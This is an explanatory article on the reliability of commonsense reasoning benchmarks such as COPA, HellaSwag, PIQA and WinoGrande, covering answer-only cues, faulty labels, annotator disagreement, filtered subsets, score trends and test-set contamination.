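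To remove the word cues, five people wrote a mirrored version of every training question, with the same two options but a new premise that makes the other one correct. In one original question, the stain came out of the shirt, and the correct cause is "I bleached the shirt", not "I patched the shirt". In the mirrored version, the shirt no longer has a hole, so the correct cause is the patching. Every option is now right once and wrong once, so the productivity of every word is exactly 50%. The original and mirrored questions, 1,000 in total, make up Balanced COPA. People got 97% of a sample of the mirrored questions right, compared with 100% of a sample of the originals, and agreed with one another less often on the mirrored ones. Some of the new premises are a little tricky. One changes "I received a package" to "I received someone's package", so that taking it to the post office becomes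 the right result.

The table shows accuracy on the original test questions. The mirrored questions changed only what the models trained on.

| Model | Training questions | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI on blog stories | None | 65.4% | 65.8% | 65.2% |
| BERT-Large | COPA | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT-Large | Balanced COPA | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa-Large | COPA | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
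| RoBERTa-Large | Balanced COPA | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

When trained on questions without the cues, BERT scored nine points lower on the easy questions and slightly higher on the hard ones, so its overall score barely changed. It had relied on the cues when they were available, but it could do about as well without them. The gain on the hard questions may partly come from training on twice as many questions. When Kavumba and colleagues trained BERT on only half of Balanced COPA, it scored 72.8% on the hard questions, less than a point above its original result.

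RoBERTa relied on the cues much less than BERT did. Its accuracy was about six points lower on hard questions than on easy ones, half of BERT's gap, and it beat BERT by 13 points on the hard questions. Kavumba and colleagues also measured how strongly individual words affected each model's scores. After training on Balanced COPA, BERT became less sensitive to several of the cue words, but RoBERTa showed no clear trend. An answer-only score of 59.6% therefore doesn't mean that RoBERTa's 87.7% came mostly from the cues.

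### Cause, effect and topic in COPA

Balanced COPA evens out the words in the options, but models can still take a shortcut by picking the option whose topic is closest to the premise's. Kavumba and colleagues found that BERT-Base, with no COPA training, reached 66.4% by choosing the option it scored as more likely to appear next to the premise. A method based on word associations in blog stories had already scored about the same.

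Two researchers at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics studied this in 2021 with three experiments on fine-tuned models. In one, they added a copy of the premise as a third option. The copy is always wrong, because an event cannot be its own cause or effect, but no option could be closer to the premise in topic. For comparison, they replaced the copy with a random sentence from the test set.

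Another experiment hid whether the question asked for a cause or an effect. These models read the supposed cause first and the supposed effect second, so the order of the sentences indicates which one the question asks for. The researchers randomized the order, which made it wrong for half of the questions. They argued that a model that relies on the order should do no better than guess on that half. DeBERTa's score should have dropped from 91.6% to about 71%.

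The last experiment used a new test set, BCOPA-CE. Each of the 500 test premises comes with two options, a real cause and a real effect, and the model must pick the cause in one question and the effect in another. One premise is "The accident was my fault", with the options "I was absent-minded" (the cause) and "I felt guilty" (the effect). A model that ignores the question gives the same answer both times and scores exactly 50%. People score 99% or more.

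| Model | Ordinary test | Random third option | Premise as third option | Cause or effect hidden | BCOPA-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5% | 59.3% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 51.5% |
| RoBERTa | 86.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 82.8% | 73.0% |
| ALBERT | 88.0% | 86.7% | 71.9% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DeBERTa | 91.6% | 90.8% | 77.9% | 87.8% | 72.3% |

BERT almost always chose the copied premise and barely distinguished causes from effects. The newer models did better, but DeBERTa still lost 19 points on BCOPA-CE. An older system that scored options with a list of causal relations taken from text was unaffected by the copied premise. Its score dropped to 61.1% when the researchers hid the question type, almost exactly as their argument implies.

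The experiment with the hidden question type is the least convincing. Asked for the effect of an event and offered only its cause and an irrelevant sentence, most people would probably choose the cause, so a high score there doesn't necessarily show that a model ignores the question. The copied premise is also a strange option that did not appear in the models' training. BCOPA-CE avoids both problems because its options are ordinary sentences and each question has a right answer.

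After training on Balanced COPA, RoBERTa's score on BCOPA-CE fell from 73.0% to 69.2%, and ALBERT's fell from 80.5% to 71.4%. A small change to the training objective worked better. For each training question, the researchers also showed the model the sentences in reverse order and penalized it for preferring either option, since neither was now correct. DeBERTa then scored 86.3% on BCOPA-CE and slightly higher than before on the ordinary test. The models could evidently learn to tell causes from effects, but COPA's training questions rarely required it, because the wrong option is rarely a real cause when the question asks for an effect.

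### SWAG with scrambled endings

Zellers and colleagues had similar suspicions about BERT's 86.7% on SWAG's validation questions, so they trained and tested it on altered versions of the dataset. Without the context, BERT still scored 74.8%. That makes k about 0.66, meaning BERT did about as well as a model that recognized two thirds of the real endings without the context and guessed on the rest.

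They then put the context back and shuffled the words of each ending. "Nervously sets her fingers on the keys" might become "keys her the on fingers sets nervously". Shuffling destroys the grammar and much of the information about who does what, but BERT's accuracy fell by less than ten points. When they removed the context as well, BERT scored 60.4%, while the best earlier model had scored 59.2% with the context and word order intact.

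BERT seems to have learned most of this during fine-tuning. It needed only 64 training questions to match the earlier models, but more than 16,000 to get near human accuracy. What it learned from SWAG also carried over poorly to HellaSwag, where it scored 34.6% overall and only 28% on the wikiHow questions, close to chance. A low score was to be expected because HellaSwag's wrong endings were chosen to fool BERT, but BERT scored about 12 points higher when trained on HellaSwag itself. Zellers and colleagues concluded that SWAG hardly required general commonsense reasoning.

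### HellaSwag without its contexts

Models stronger than BERT-Large used clues in HellaSwag's endings that the filter had missed. When Hoffmann and colleagues scored the endings without the context, their smallest model, with 44 million parameters, got 25.8%, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy rose with every increase in size, up to 57.0% for Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. Part of the improvement that larger models show on HellaSwag therefore does not depend on the context.

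In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) got a similar result by showing models only the endings and asking them to pick one by letter. After ten solved examples, Llama 2 70B chose correctly 58.5% of the time. HellaSwag had the highest answer-only score of their three benchmarks. It was also the only one in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, and the paper suggests that the difference in style lets models identify the right answer.

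Models can choose the right ending without the context much more often after training on the endings. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on HellaSwag's endings alone, and it reached 87% accuracy. They repeated the test on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that Chizhov and colleagues had selected to reduce such problems. Models that had not been trained on the endings did worse without the context on this subset, but the fine-tuned model scored 93%. The selection had removed the cues that untrained models use but left others that a model can learn from training.

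The most detailed results come from Chizhov and colleagues, who compared ten models' answers question by question. Eight of the models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and two had 32 billion. Each model answered the validation questions with and without the context, and on average about 68% of the answers stayed the same. Replacing the context with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, gave broadly similar results, although a few models changed their answers more often.

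An unchanged answer can be right or wrong, so the average is a poor measure of how much the context helps. The breakdown for Qwen 2.5 32B is more informative.

| Qwen 2.5 32B's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Right with and without the context | 60% |
| The same wrong ending both times | 12% |
| Right only with the context | 24% |
| Right only without the context | 2% |
| Two different wrong endings | 3% |

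The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Adding the rows gives 84% accuracy with the context and 62% without it, so the context adds 22 points. Guessing would give 25%. Qwen beats that by 59 points, and it can get 37 of them from the endings alone.

How much the context helps can also depend on how the model answers. When the two large models chose a numbered ending from a list, the context still raised Qwen's score by 22 points. It raised OLMo 2 32B's score by 22 points under log-likelihood scoring and 36 points with the list. The gain was larger with the list mainly because OLMo did much worse in that format when it had no context.

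Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the context plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases, which goes a bit too far. In one HellaSwag question, a bearded man talks to the camera, and the right ending is that he "holds up a razor and begins shaving his face". In the other endings, he scrubs the floor with a towel, plays on somebody else's flute or eats on a ladder. Shaving is the most sensible of the four with or without the context, so even a model that used the context would give the same answer both times. The unchanged answers do show that such questions can't distinguish a model that uses the context from one that ignores it. A model can therefore answer them correctly without representing the state of the scene.

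The ten models also tended to succeed on the same questions. Without the context, they scored 47% on average, and all ten were right on the same 18% of questions. If their successes had been unrelated, all ten would have been right on fewer than one question in a thousand. All ten were wrong on another 25%, whereas ten models guessing at random would all be wrong on only about 6%. On the questions they all missed, the endings alone seem to point the models toward a wrong answer.

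### Length and contamination

Averaged log-likelihoods favor longer endings. In half of HellaSwag's questions, the shortest ending is more than 17% shorter than the longest. Averaging over bytes instead of tokens doesn't remove the effect.

Length doesn't explain the high answer-only scores. Chizhov and colleagues' counts show that the right ending is the longest in 23% of questions and the shortest in another 23%, close to the 25% expected by chance with four options. Hoffmann and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option did about as well as guessing. The length bias still makes some questions easier and others harder for reasons unrelated to common sense.

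Another possible explanation is contamination, since a model that had seen the questions and answers in training might not need the context. Chizhov and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, the models often chose the same wrong ending with and without the context. Pythia did this on 39% of the questions and chose the same right ending on only 32%, whereas a model that had memorized the labels should mostly be right. Second, validation questions resembled their nearest neighbors in HellaSwag's training set about equally whether or not removing the context changed a model's answer.

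Balepur and colleagues tested for memorization more directly. They gave models the question but made all four options identical copies of the right answer, or left them blank, and asked for the letter of the correct one. Only a model that had memorized the letter could do well, and none did much better than a baseline that always picks the most common letter.

These tests are evidence that the models didn't memorize the questions, but weaker evidence that they didn't memorize the texts behind them. HellaSwag's right endings come from real captions and articles, so a model trained on the original article might assign the real ending a higher probability even if it was never trained on HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out contamination in models whose training data is secret.

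### PIQA, Global PIQA and WinoGrande

Chizhov and colleagues turned their checks into a software package, BenCheck, and ran it on other benchmarks with Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. One was the English part of Global PIQA, a newer multilingual benchmark related to PIQA, with manually corrected questions. The table shows their results next to those of Hoffmann and colleagues for Gopher.

| Benchmark | Chance | Gopher, options only | Gopher, full question | Gemma, options only | Gemma, filler text | Gemma, full question |
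|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 64.6% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 77.1% | 71.4% | 86.4% |
| Global PIQA (English) | 50% | – | – | 79.7% | 70.0% | 84.6% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 49.8% | 49.0% | 58.9% |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | – | – | – |

The context matters least on PIQA, where removing it lowers Gopher's score by seven points and Gemma's by nine. On Global PIQA the drop is only five points, but the English part has about a hundred questions, so a difference of that size could easily be noise. Better editing gave Global PIQA fewer grammatical mistakes than PIQA, but it didn't make the goals more necessary for picking the right option.

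A model that scores high on PIQA from the answers alone may still be using physical knowledge. PIQA's solutions usually mention the tools and materials, so a reader of the two solutions about the bottle and the yolk can guess that the goal is to separate an egg. Choosing the solution that works still takes some knowledge of suction. In HellaSwag, by contrast, some wrong endings make no sense in any context.

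The filler text lowered Gemma's scores by another 6 to 12 points on the first three benchmarks. A Latin paragraph contains no information about the label, so the scores presumably drop because it confuses the model. An answer-only score therefore depends on how the evaluator removes the context, and a single figure is not an exact measure of a benchmark's cues.

WinoGrande is the clear exception, with answer-only scores at chance for both models. Gemma's answers with and without the context agreed 49.6% of the time, about as often as two random guesses would. Chizhov and colleagues attribute this to the options, which are single words and so can't contain clumsy grammar or revealing detail. In Hoffmann and colleagues' version, Gopher scored only 50.8%, even though it still saw the part of the sentence after the blank.

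The filter that Sakaguchi and colleagues used to build WinoGrande probably helped too. As *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) explains, they used RoBERTa to convert every question into a list of numbers, then trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data to predict the correct option from those numbers. They discarded questions that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process. This filter removed whole questions, whereas the one used for SWAG and HellaSwag replaced the easy wrong options. Sakaguchi and colleagues built it because they worried that models were getting existing benchmarks "right for the wrong reasons".

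A benchmark can have shortcuts even when a model that sees only the answer options scores at chance. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) points out that a cue can lie in the combination of context and option, where an answer-only test cannot find it. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, some examples count as hard because a model given only the second sentence gets them wrong. The paper found that adding a single word from the first sentence was enough to solve 15% of these. Matching topics in COPA is a shortcut of this kind, since it requires the premise but no understanding of causes.

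### Whether models ignore the context when they have it

An answer-only test removes the context, so it can't directly show what a model does when the context is present. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), by Srikanth and Rudinger, tests this on SNLI and a related dataset. They took examples that a model could label correctly from one sentence alone and edited the other sentence so that the correct label changed. A model trained on both sentences had learned to use the context and could override the cue in the unedited sentence. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and to models that learn from examples in the prompt. Its results were more mixed, and some models still relied on the cues, depending on the task and the data.

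Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, ran a similar check on six commonsense question sets, including PIQA and Social IQa but not HellaSwag. They searched for pairs of questions in which the right answer to each was a wrong option for the other. For example, one question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and another asks what increases moisture. Both can have the options "the sun" and "rain", but the sun is the right answer to the first and rain to the second. A model that looks only at the options can get no more than half of such questions right on average.

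They collected 820 of these questions and compared how twelve models ranked on them and on the original sets. The rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten, which means that only about three or four of the 66 possible pairs of models changed order. No model had earned a high rank just by exploiting the options. This is good evidence about the rankings but weaker evidence about the scores, because if cues added ten points to every model's score, all the scores would be too high but the order would stay the same.

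Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger studied how models answer without a context. They asked models to write down the question that the options seemed to belong to and then answer it. On HellaSwag, three of their four models did better this way than by choosing directly. Inferring a likely situation from four possible endings takes some common sense, but it isn't the task HellaSwag's makers intended.

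Models that write out their reasoning make this easier to study. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve such models on three knowledge and science benchmarks, showing them only the answer options. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%. The researchers sorted 180 of the written explanations by strategy. Some were shallow, as when a model picked 1.5 for being the "messiest" number on a list. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the missing question. Their guessed questions matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time when they chose the right answer, compared with 9% when they chose the wrong one. The explanations passed the usual checks, but they may not reflect how the models reached their answers. The study did not cover HellaSwag, where shallow strategies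 probably work better than on school science questions because the endings are machine-written.

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options altogether. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches the correct one. They found that this agreed with human graders much better than multiple choice did on questions from mathematics and the sciences. But the method needs questions specific enough to have only one correct answer, apart from differences in wording, and HellaSwag's contexts allow many sensible continuations. For example, after a sentence about a dog trying to avoid a bath, a writer could continue from "She" in many ways, and only the list of options makes one of them correct.

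## Faulty questions and disputed answers

Many HellaSwag questions have obvious faults. One describes men playing lacrosse in a large green field while people watch. In the ending labeled correct, the men run from side to side and try to score, and "field" is misspelled as "ield". An ending labeled incorrect, in which they run around in a field playing lacrosse, is just as sensible and has no typo. In another incorrect ending, they hold T-shirts and watch "int lacrosse", which is gibberish in any context.

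Edwin Chen used this example in a 2023 blog post for Surge AI, a company that sells labeled data. Its workers checked 300 random validation questions and found errors in 107 of them, or 36%. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about five points either way. The workers counted a question as an error if a distractor was at least as good as the label, or if a reader could reject a distractor without the context. Chen gave only the combined figure, which is less useful because the two faults push scores in opposite directions.

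Some of Chen's complaints are weaker than the lacrosse one. In one distractor for a question about a race, the runners go up a hill backwards. Chen calls this perfectly sensible for a fun race and argues that marking it wrong penalizes creativity. But the task in HellaSwag is to choose the most plausible ending, and people rarely run backwards in races.

### Counting the faults with a model

In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, annotate all 10,042 validation questions. In one round it looked for bad grammar and nonsense. In another it judged whether the ending labelled correct was the best one and whether any other ending was equally good. The paper was later revised as *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, with a new set of annotations. The table shows the share of questions with each fault.

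| Fault | First version, all | Video captions | wikiHow | Later version, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical context | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% | 30.9% |
| Ungrammatical distractor(s) | 39.4% | 43.5% | 37.5% | 68.6% |
| Nonsensical or implausible distractor(s) | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% | 85.1% |
| Ungrammatical label | 6.1% | 11.7% | 3.4% | – |
| Several correct options | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% | 8.0% |
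| No good option | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% | – |
| Wrong label | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 1.1% |

The two versions report similar rates of implausible distractors but differ on most other faults. The later one reports far more ungrammatical distractors and fewer than half as many questions with several correct options. Since the questions were the same, the differences must come from how the annotation was done. In the later version, two human annotators also checked 100 questions. They agreed that 40% had implausible distractors, less than half the model's rate, and hardly agreed at all on which questions had a valid alternative, so the 8.0% figure is rough.

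It is also debatable whether an implausible distractor is a fault. Zellers and colleagues wanted wrong endings that people would find ridiculous, so a rate of 85% partly means that their method worked. Endings are a problem when they are ridiculous even without the context. For example, a wikiHow question about getting good grades in economics has a distractor that recommends new textbooks by Shakespeare, which people can reject without reading the question.

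The captions have the worst grammar. The ungrammatical contexts came from them, although Chizhov and colleagues blame GPT.

Despite these faults, the critics accept that the label is usually the best option. In the first version, Claude agreed with the label in 96.3% of questions, although in some of those it rated another ending equally good. Claude had the label when it judged each question, which may have made it more likely to agree.

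### Which faults raise scores and which lower them

A distractor with bad grammar or an absurd detail tends to raise scores, as the answer-only tests suggest. A wrong label or a distractor as good as the labeled answer lowers the score of a model that chooses sensibly. Under log-likelihood scoring, a typo in the labeled answer also lowers the score, because misspelled words are improbable. The effect of errors in the context is harder to predict, because the model reads the same faulty text before every option.

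Chizhov and colleagues rescored ten models to see how much equally good distractors had lowered their accuracy. They gave credit for any ending that Claude had judged to be as good as the labeled one. Every model's accuracy rose, so some of the answers originally marked wrong were reasonable, at least by Claude's judgment.

A rough calculation suggests that the share of HellaSwag questions with two equally good best endings is closer to 8.0% than to 21.1%. A reader who always picked the best ending, and guessed when two were tied, would miss half of the tied questions. That reader would score about 89% if 21.1% of questions had ties, and 96% if 8.0% did. The human majority vote scored 95.6%, and Qwen 2.5 32B scored 92% when it chose from a numbered list. Qwen's score isn't conclusive, because a model might recognize the answer marked correct by its style even when a distractor makes equal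 sense.

The questions with no good option give a more direct measurement. Chizhov and colleagues expected models to do no better on them than random guessing, which would give 25%, but the two large models they tested scored much higher.

| Model and method | All questions | Questions with no good option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, numbered list | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, log-likelihood | 84% | 70% |
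| OLMo 2 32B, numbered list | 86% | 75% |
| OLMo 2 32B, log-likelihood | 87% | 75% |

Either the ending labeled correct is still the least bad of the four, or the models can recognize it some other way. These questions make up about 4% of the set, and accuracy on them is 9 to 14 points lower, so they reduce a model's overall score by only about half a point.

### When the most plausible option isn't the label

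A grammatical question can still have a doubtful label. In a Social IQa question, Ash has retaken a failed test and redeemed themselves, and the options for how Ash will feel are "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud". The label is not "proud", although people rated it the most likely answer, giving it an average of 4.8 on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), compared with 4.2 for "relieved" and 3.6 for "accomplished".

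The example comes from Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*. They took 125 questions from Social IQa and 125 from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of general everyday knowledge with five options per question. Five people rated each of the 1,000 options. Nobody rated more than one option from the same question, so the raters judged each option on its own.

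In 22.4% of the questions from each benchmark, the option with the highest average rating was not the one labeled correct. Reading through these questions, the researchers mostly found ambiguity or options that didn't fit the question. In one, Skylar goes back to check whether the stove is off, and the question is what Skylar needs to do before this. The options are "anxious", "good" and "needed to have turned on the toaster". A comparison group of questions, where the ratings matched the label, had far fewer problems.

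However, the 22.4% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Palta and colleagues' averages imply that, in the disputed questions, the top-rated option beat the label by only about half a point. With five raters per option, one or two unusual ratings could account for that gap. When the researchers showed other people the complete questions and asked them to pick the best option, the majority chose the label in more than 87% of cases.

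The table shows how often models and people chose the label when they saw all the options. A question is "disputed" if its top-rated option was not the label.

| | Social IQa, disputed | Social IQa, other | CommonsenseQA, disputed | CommonsenseQA, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% | 63.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 59.3% | 92.0% |
| People | 71.2% | 94.4% | 70.4% | 92.6% |

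Both models and people chose the label much less often on the disputed questions. Palta and colleagues write that the drop is larger for models. This is true on Social IQa (30 points for models, 23 for people) but not for the average model on CommonsenseQA (19 points, against 22 for people). The disputed questions can also hide differences between models. Two versions of the Yi model, with 9 and 34 billion parameters, tied at 87.0% on the whole Social IQa sample, but on the around 90 undisputed questions the larger one scored 94.4% and the smaller one 91.0%, a difference of three answers.

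### How far people agree about common sense

Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, measured how much labels depend on who provides them. They studied TG-CSR and ComVE, not HellaSwag or COPA. Six annotators labeled TG-CSR, which asks about situations such as a camping trip. For ComVE, 244 crowd workers judged whether 2,000 short sentences were plausible, with five judgments per sentence.

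Their measures come from *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about inconsistent human judgments, such as the sentences that different judges give for similar crimes. Level noise captures the fact that some people are more lenient than others:

level noise = standard deviation of the annotators' average labels

If three people call 50%, 60% and 70% of the same sentences plausible, the level noise is about 0.08. Pattern noise, in the version that Kejriwal and colleagues adapted for benchmarks, is about particular questions:

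pattern noise = standard deviation, across questions, of the spread of labels within each question

The spread within a question is itself a standard deviation and is zero when everyone gives the same label, so pattern noise is zero if people agree on every question. It would also be zero if every question divided people equally, as the researchers acknowledge, so it measures how unevenly disagreement is distributed across questions more than how much there is.

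They found both kinds of noise in both datasets. Changing whose labels served as the standard shifted estimates of human performance by almost 10 percent in some cases, and estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 percent. A lead of a point or two on a benchmark like these may reflect only the choice of annotators. But the ComVE workers saw one sentence at a time, whereas the original task is to choose the more plausible of two, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple". People would probably disagree less if they saw both sentences. In Palta and colleagues' study, people's choices matched the label more often when they could compare the options.

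Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, question whether common sense has correct labels. They used judgments from 2,046 people on 4,407 statements, and about 23 people judged each statement. Each person said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would. Of the 21 people who saw "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed.

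The researchers combined the two answers into a score for each statement. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed, which is 73% of the way from an even split to unanimity. Of those 22 people, 21 (95%) correctly predicted that most people would agree. The score is the geometric mean of the two percentages, √(0.73 × 0.95), or 83%. The researchers also repeatedly split the participants into random halves and scored the statements separately in each half. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged only 0.60.

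This correlation understates how stable the scores are, because each half has only about a dozen judgments per statement. Scores from the full group would have a reliability of about 0.75 after the standard correction for test length. The statements also include many proverbs and opinions, which HellaSwag and COPA mostly avoid. Nguyen and colleagues found more agreement about facts than opinions, about the physical world than social life, and about literal statements than figures of speech. Their criticism therefore applies more to Social IQa than to COPA, where two people independently gave the same answer to nearly every question.

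### Repair by filtering

Chizhov and colleagues used Claude's annotations to select GoldenSwag, a cleaner subset of HellaSwag. They removed 4,064 questions with ungrammatical or nonsensical contexts, another 1,975 with ungrammatical distractors, and 191 with faults in the label's wording. They then dropped 695 questions in which Claude found a wrong label, no good option or several correct ones, and 510 in which the options differed too much in length. Finally, they removed 1,076 questions that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without the context. This left 1,525 questions, about 15% of the original set.

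The small models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, and the large ones scored higher. Without the context, the small models scored below chance, but GoldenSwag's last filter had removed the questions they tended to answer correctly without it.

The filters also kept nonsensical distractors that were grammatical. Claude had found only about 490 of HellaSwag's questions (4.9%) to be free of faults, so at least two thirds of GoldenSwag must still have some fault, most likely an absurd distractor. Removing those questions as well would have left a very small benchmark.

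Mousavi and colleagues (2026) filtered Social IQa less severely, keeping about 1,300 of roughly 2,000 validation questions. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on this filtered set, GoldenSwag and the original versions of both in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. Filtering barely changed the models' ranking, and they found no reliable evidence that it made scores better predictors of performance on other tasks.

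Filtering changes what a benchmark is about. Nearly a third of HellaSwag's validation questions (3,243) come from video captions, but only 27 of these are in GoldenSwag. Almost all the caption contexts have grammatical mistakes, so the rule about contexts was enough to remove most of them. Correcting the mistakes by hand would have been slower but would have kept more of the scenes. The captions describe particular people doing something at a particular moment, such as the men playing lacrosse. The other 98% of GoldenSwag comes from wikiHow, where a typical passage gives general advice, such as how to study economics.

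## How scores reached the ceiling

COPA scores took about ten years to get close to 100%, and HellaSwag scores took about four to reach the human level. The scores along the way are not strictly comparable, because some systems had trained on the benchmark's own questions while others were given only a few solved examples or none.

| Year | System | COPA accuracy | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
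| 2011 | PMI on blog stories | 65.4% | Word counts only |
| 2019 | BERT-Large | 76.5% | Fine-tuned |
| 2019 | RoBERTa-Large | 87.7% | Fine-tuned |
| 2019 | T5-11B | 94.8% | Fine-tuned |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 92.0% | 32 solved examples in the prompt |
| 2021 | DeBERTa (ensemble) | 98.4% | Fine-tuned |
| 2022 | ST-MoE-32B | 99.2% | Fine-tuned |

The developers reported the last four scores themselves, using SuperGLUE's version of the test. Microsoft got the DeBERTa score by combining the outputs of several trained models, called an ensemble. A single, smaller DeBERTa model scored 91.6% in the Shanghai experiments.

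For HellaSwag, the table also gives the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model on general text. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists the first four numbers. The last is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, since OpenAI has not published the figure.

| Year | System | HellaSwag accuracy | Preparation | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT-Large | 47.3% | Fine-tuned | 5 × 10²⁰ |
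| 2019 | RoBERTa-Large | 85.2% | Fine-tuned | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 79.3% | Few-shot | 3 × 10²³ |
| 2021 | UNICORN (built on T5-11B) | 93.9% | Fine-tuned on six commonsense datasets | 3 × 10²² |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 95.3% | 10 solved examples | 2 × 10²⁵ |

GPT-4's score depends on the ten examples. When Google tested the same model with only one example, it scored 92.3%. How a model is prepared also matters on WinoGrande. According to *WinoWhat*, the best model scored 79.1% in 2019, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% with a few solved examples, well below the human score of 94%. ST-MoE-32B had already reached 96.1% in 2022 after fine-tuning.

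### The forecast of a billion GPU-hours

In 2019, Zellers and colleagues estimated that reaching human accuracy on HellaSwag would take 10⁹ hours of training on an RTX 2080 Ti, a fast graphics card of the day, unless algorithms or hardware improved. That is more than 100,000 years on one card. They plotted the scores of existing models against their training time, converted to hours on this card, and extended the line.

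The card's 4,352 cores can each do two operations per cycle at about 1.5 billion cycles a second, which makes roughly 13 trillion operations a second. A billion hours at that speed is

10⁹ × 3,600 × 1.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

Training rarely keeps a chip fully busy. At 30% of the maximum speed, the total is about 1.4 × 10²⁵. These figures assume single-precision arithmetic, and using the card's special half-precision units would raise them about fourfold. The original conversion was also rough because it treated moving data into memory as the main bottleneck.

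On these assumptions, the forecast matches GPT-4 almost exactly. This is partly a coincidence, because the forecast used models fine-tuned on HellaSwag, while GPT-4 saw only ten examples. UNICORN is the fairer comparison. It came within two points of the human score using between 400 and 1,500 times less computing than predicted. That gap is uncertain, because the human score of 95.6% comes from 400 questions and so has a standard error of about one point.

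The forecast proved wrong almost immediately. It implied a gain of about 10 points for each tenfold increase in computing, but RoBERTa scored 38 points higher than BERT-Large with eight times as much computing. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT-Large but trained for longer on about ten times as much text. Some of the gain probably also came from how the questions were chosen, because the filter had kept wrong endings that BERT-Large misclassified as right.

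### Larger models and fine-tuning

Bigger models do better even when the test conditions stay the same. *Gaperon*, a 2025 report on a set of French and English models, includes scores for other developers' models, such as OLMo 2, for comparison. It gives OLMo 2's zero-shot HellaSwag score as 68.3% with 1.5 billion parameters and 80.5% with 7 billion. With five solved examples, the 7-billion version scored 81.7% and the 32-billion version 86.8%.

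Fine-tuning on HellaSwag's training questions can raise a model's score more than a large increase in size. The fine-tuned model UNICORN beat GPT-3 by about 15 points, although its underlying model took a tenth of the computing to train. In the original HellaSwag experiments, freezing BERT-Base's parameters and training only a small network on top of it lowered its score by about four points.

A model learns the style of the wrong endings, among other things, from the training questions, which is how a small model could reach 87% without seeing any contexts. *PerCoR* (2025), which introduces a Persian benchmark, also describes new versions of HellaSwag with wrong endings taken from human-written text. Its results suggest that models relied partly on stylistic flaws in the original endings. These cues can't explain the whole rise, because removing the context still lowers large models' scores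 by 20 points or more.

### Contamination

A model's training data may contain HellaSwag's public validation questions, or only the articles and captions behind them.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked questions in four recent base models, which have not yet had the additional training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved questions and a new one, then let it keep writing after it had answered. If it then wrote out another test question word for word, with all its options and the answer, they counted that question as leaked. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, reproduced 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science benchmark. None of the four models reproduced any questions from HellaSwag or PIQA.

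The models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but this is weaker evidence of a leak because a model that has one sentence of a pair in its prompt can produce the other by changing a word. The models' failure to reproduce any of HellaSwag does not rule out a leak, since a model could recognize the right ending without being able to recite all four.

*Gaperon* shows how much leaked questions could raise scores. The researchers deliberately trained some of their models on a mix of benchmark test sets and ordinary text.

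| Gaperon model | HellaSwag without the test sets | HellaSwag with the test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.8% | 53.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| 24 billion parameters | 75.6% | 88.3% |

The two smaller models gained less than two points, while the largest gained almost 13. Contamination can therefore raise a large model's score substantially, but not necessarily to a near-perfect level. The deliberately contaminated 24-billion-parameter model still scored seven points below GPT-4.

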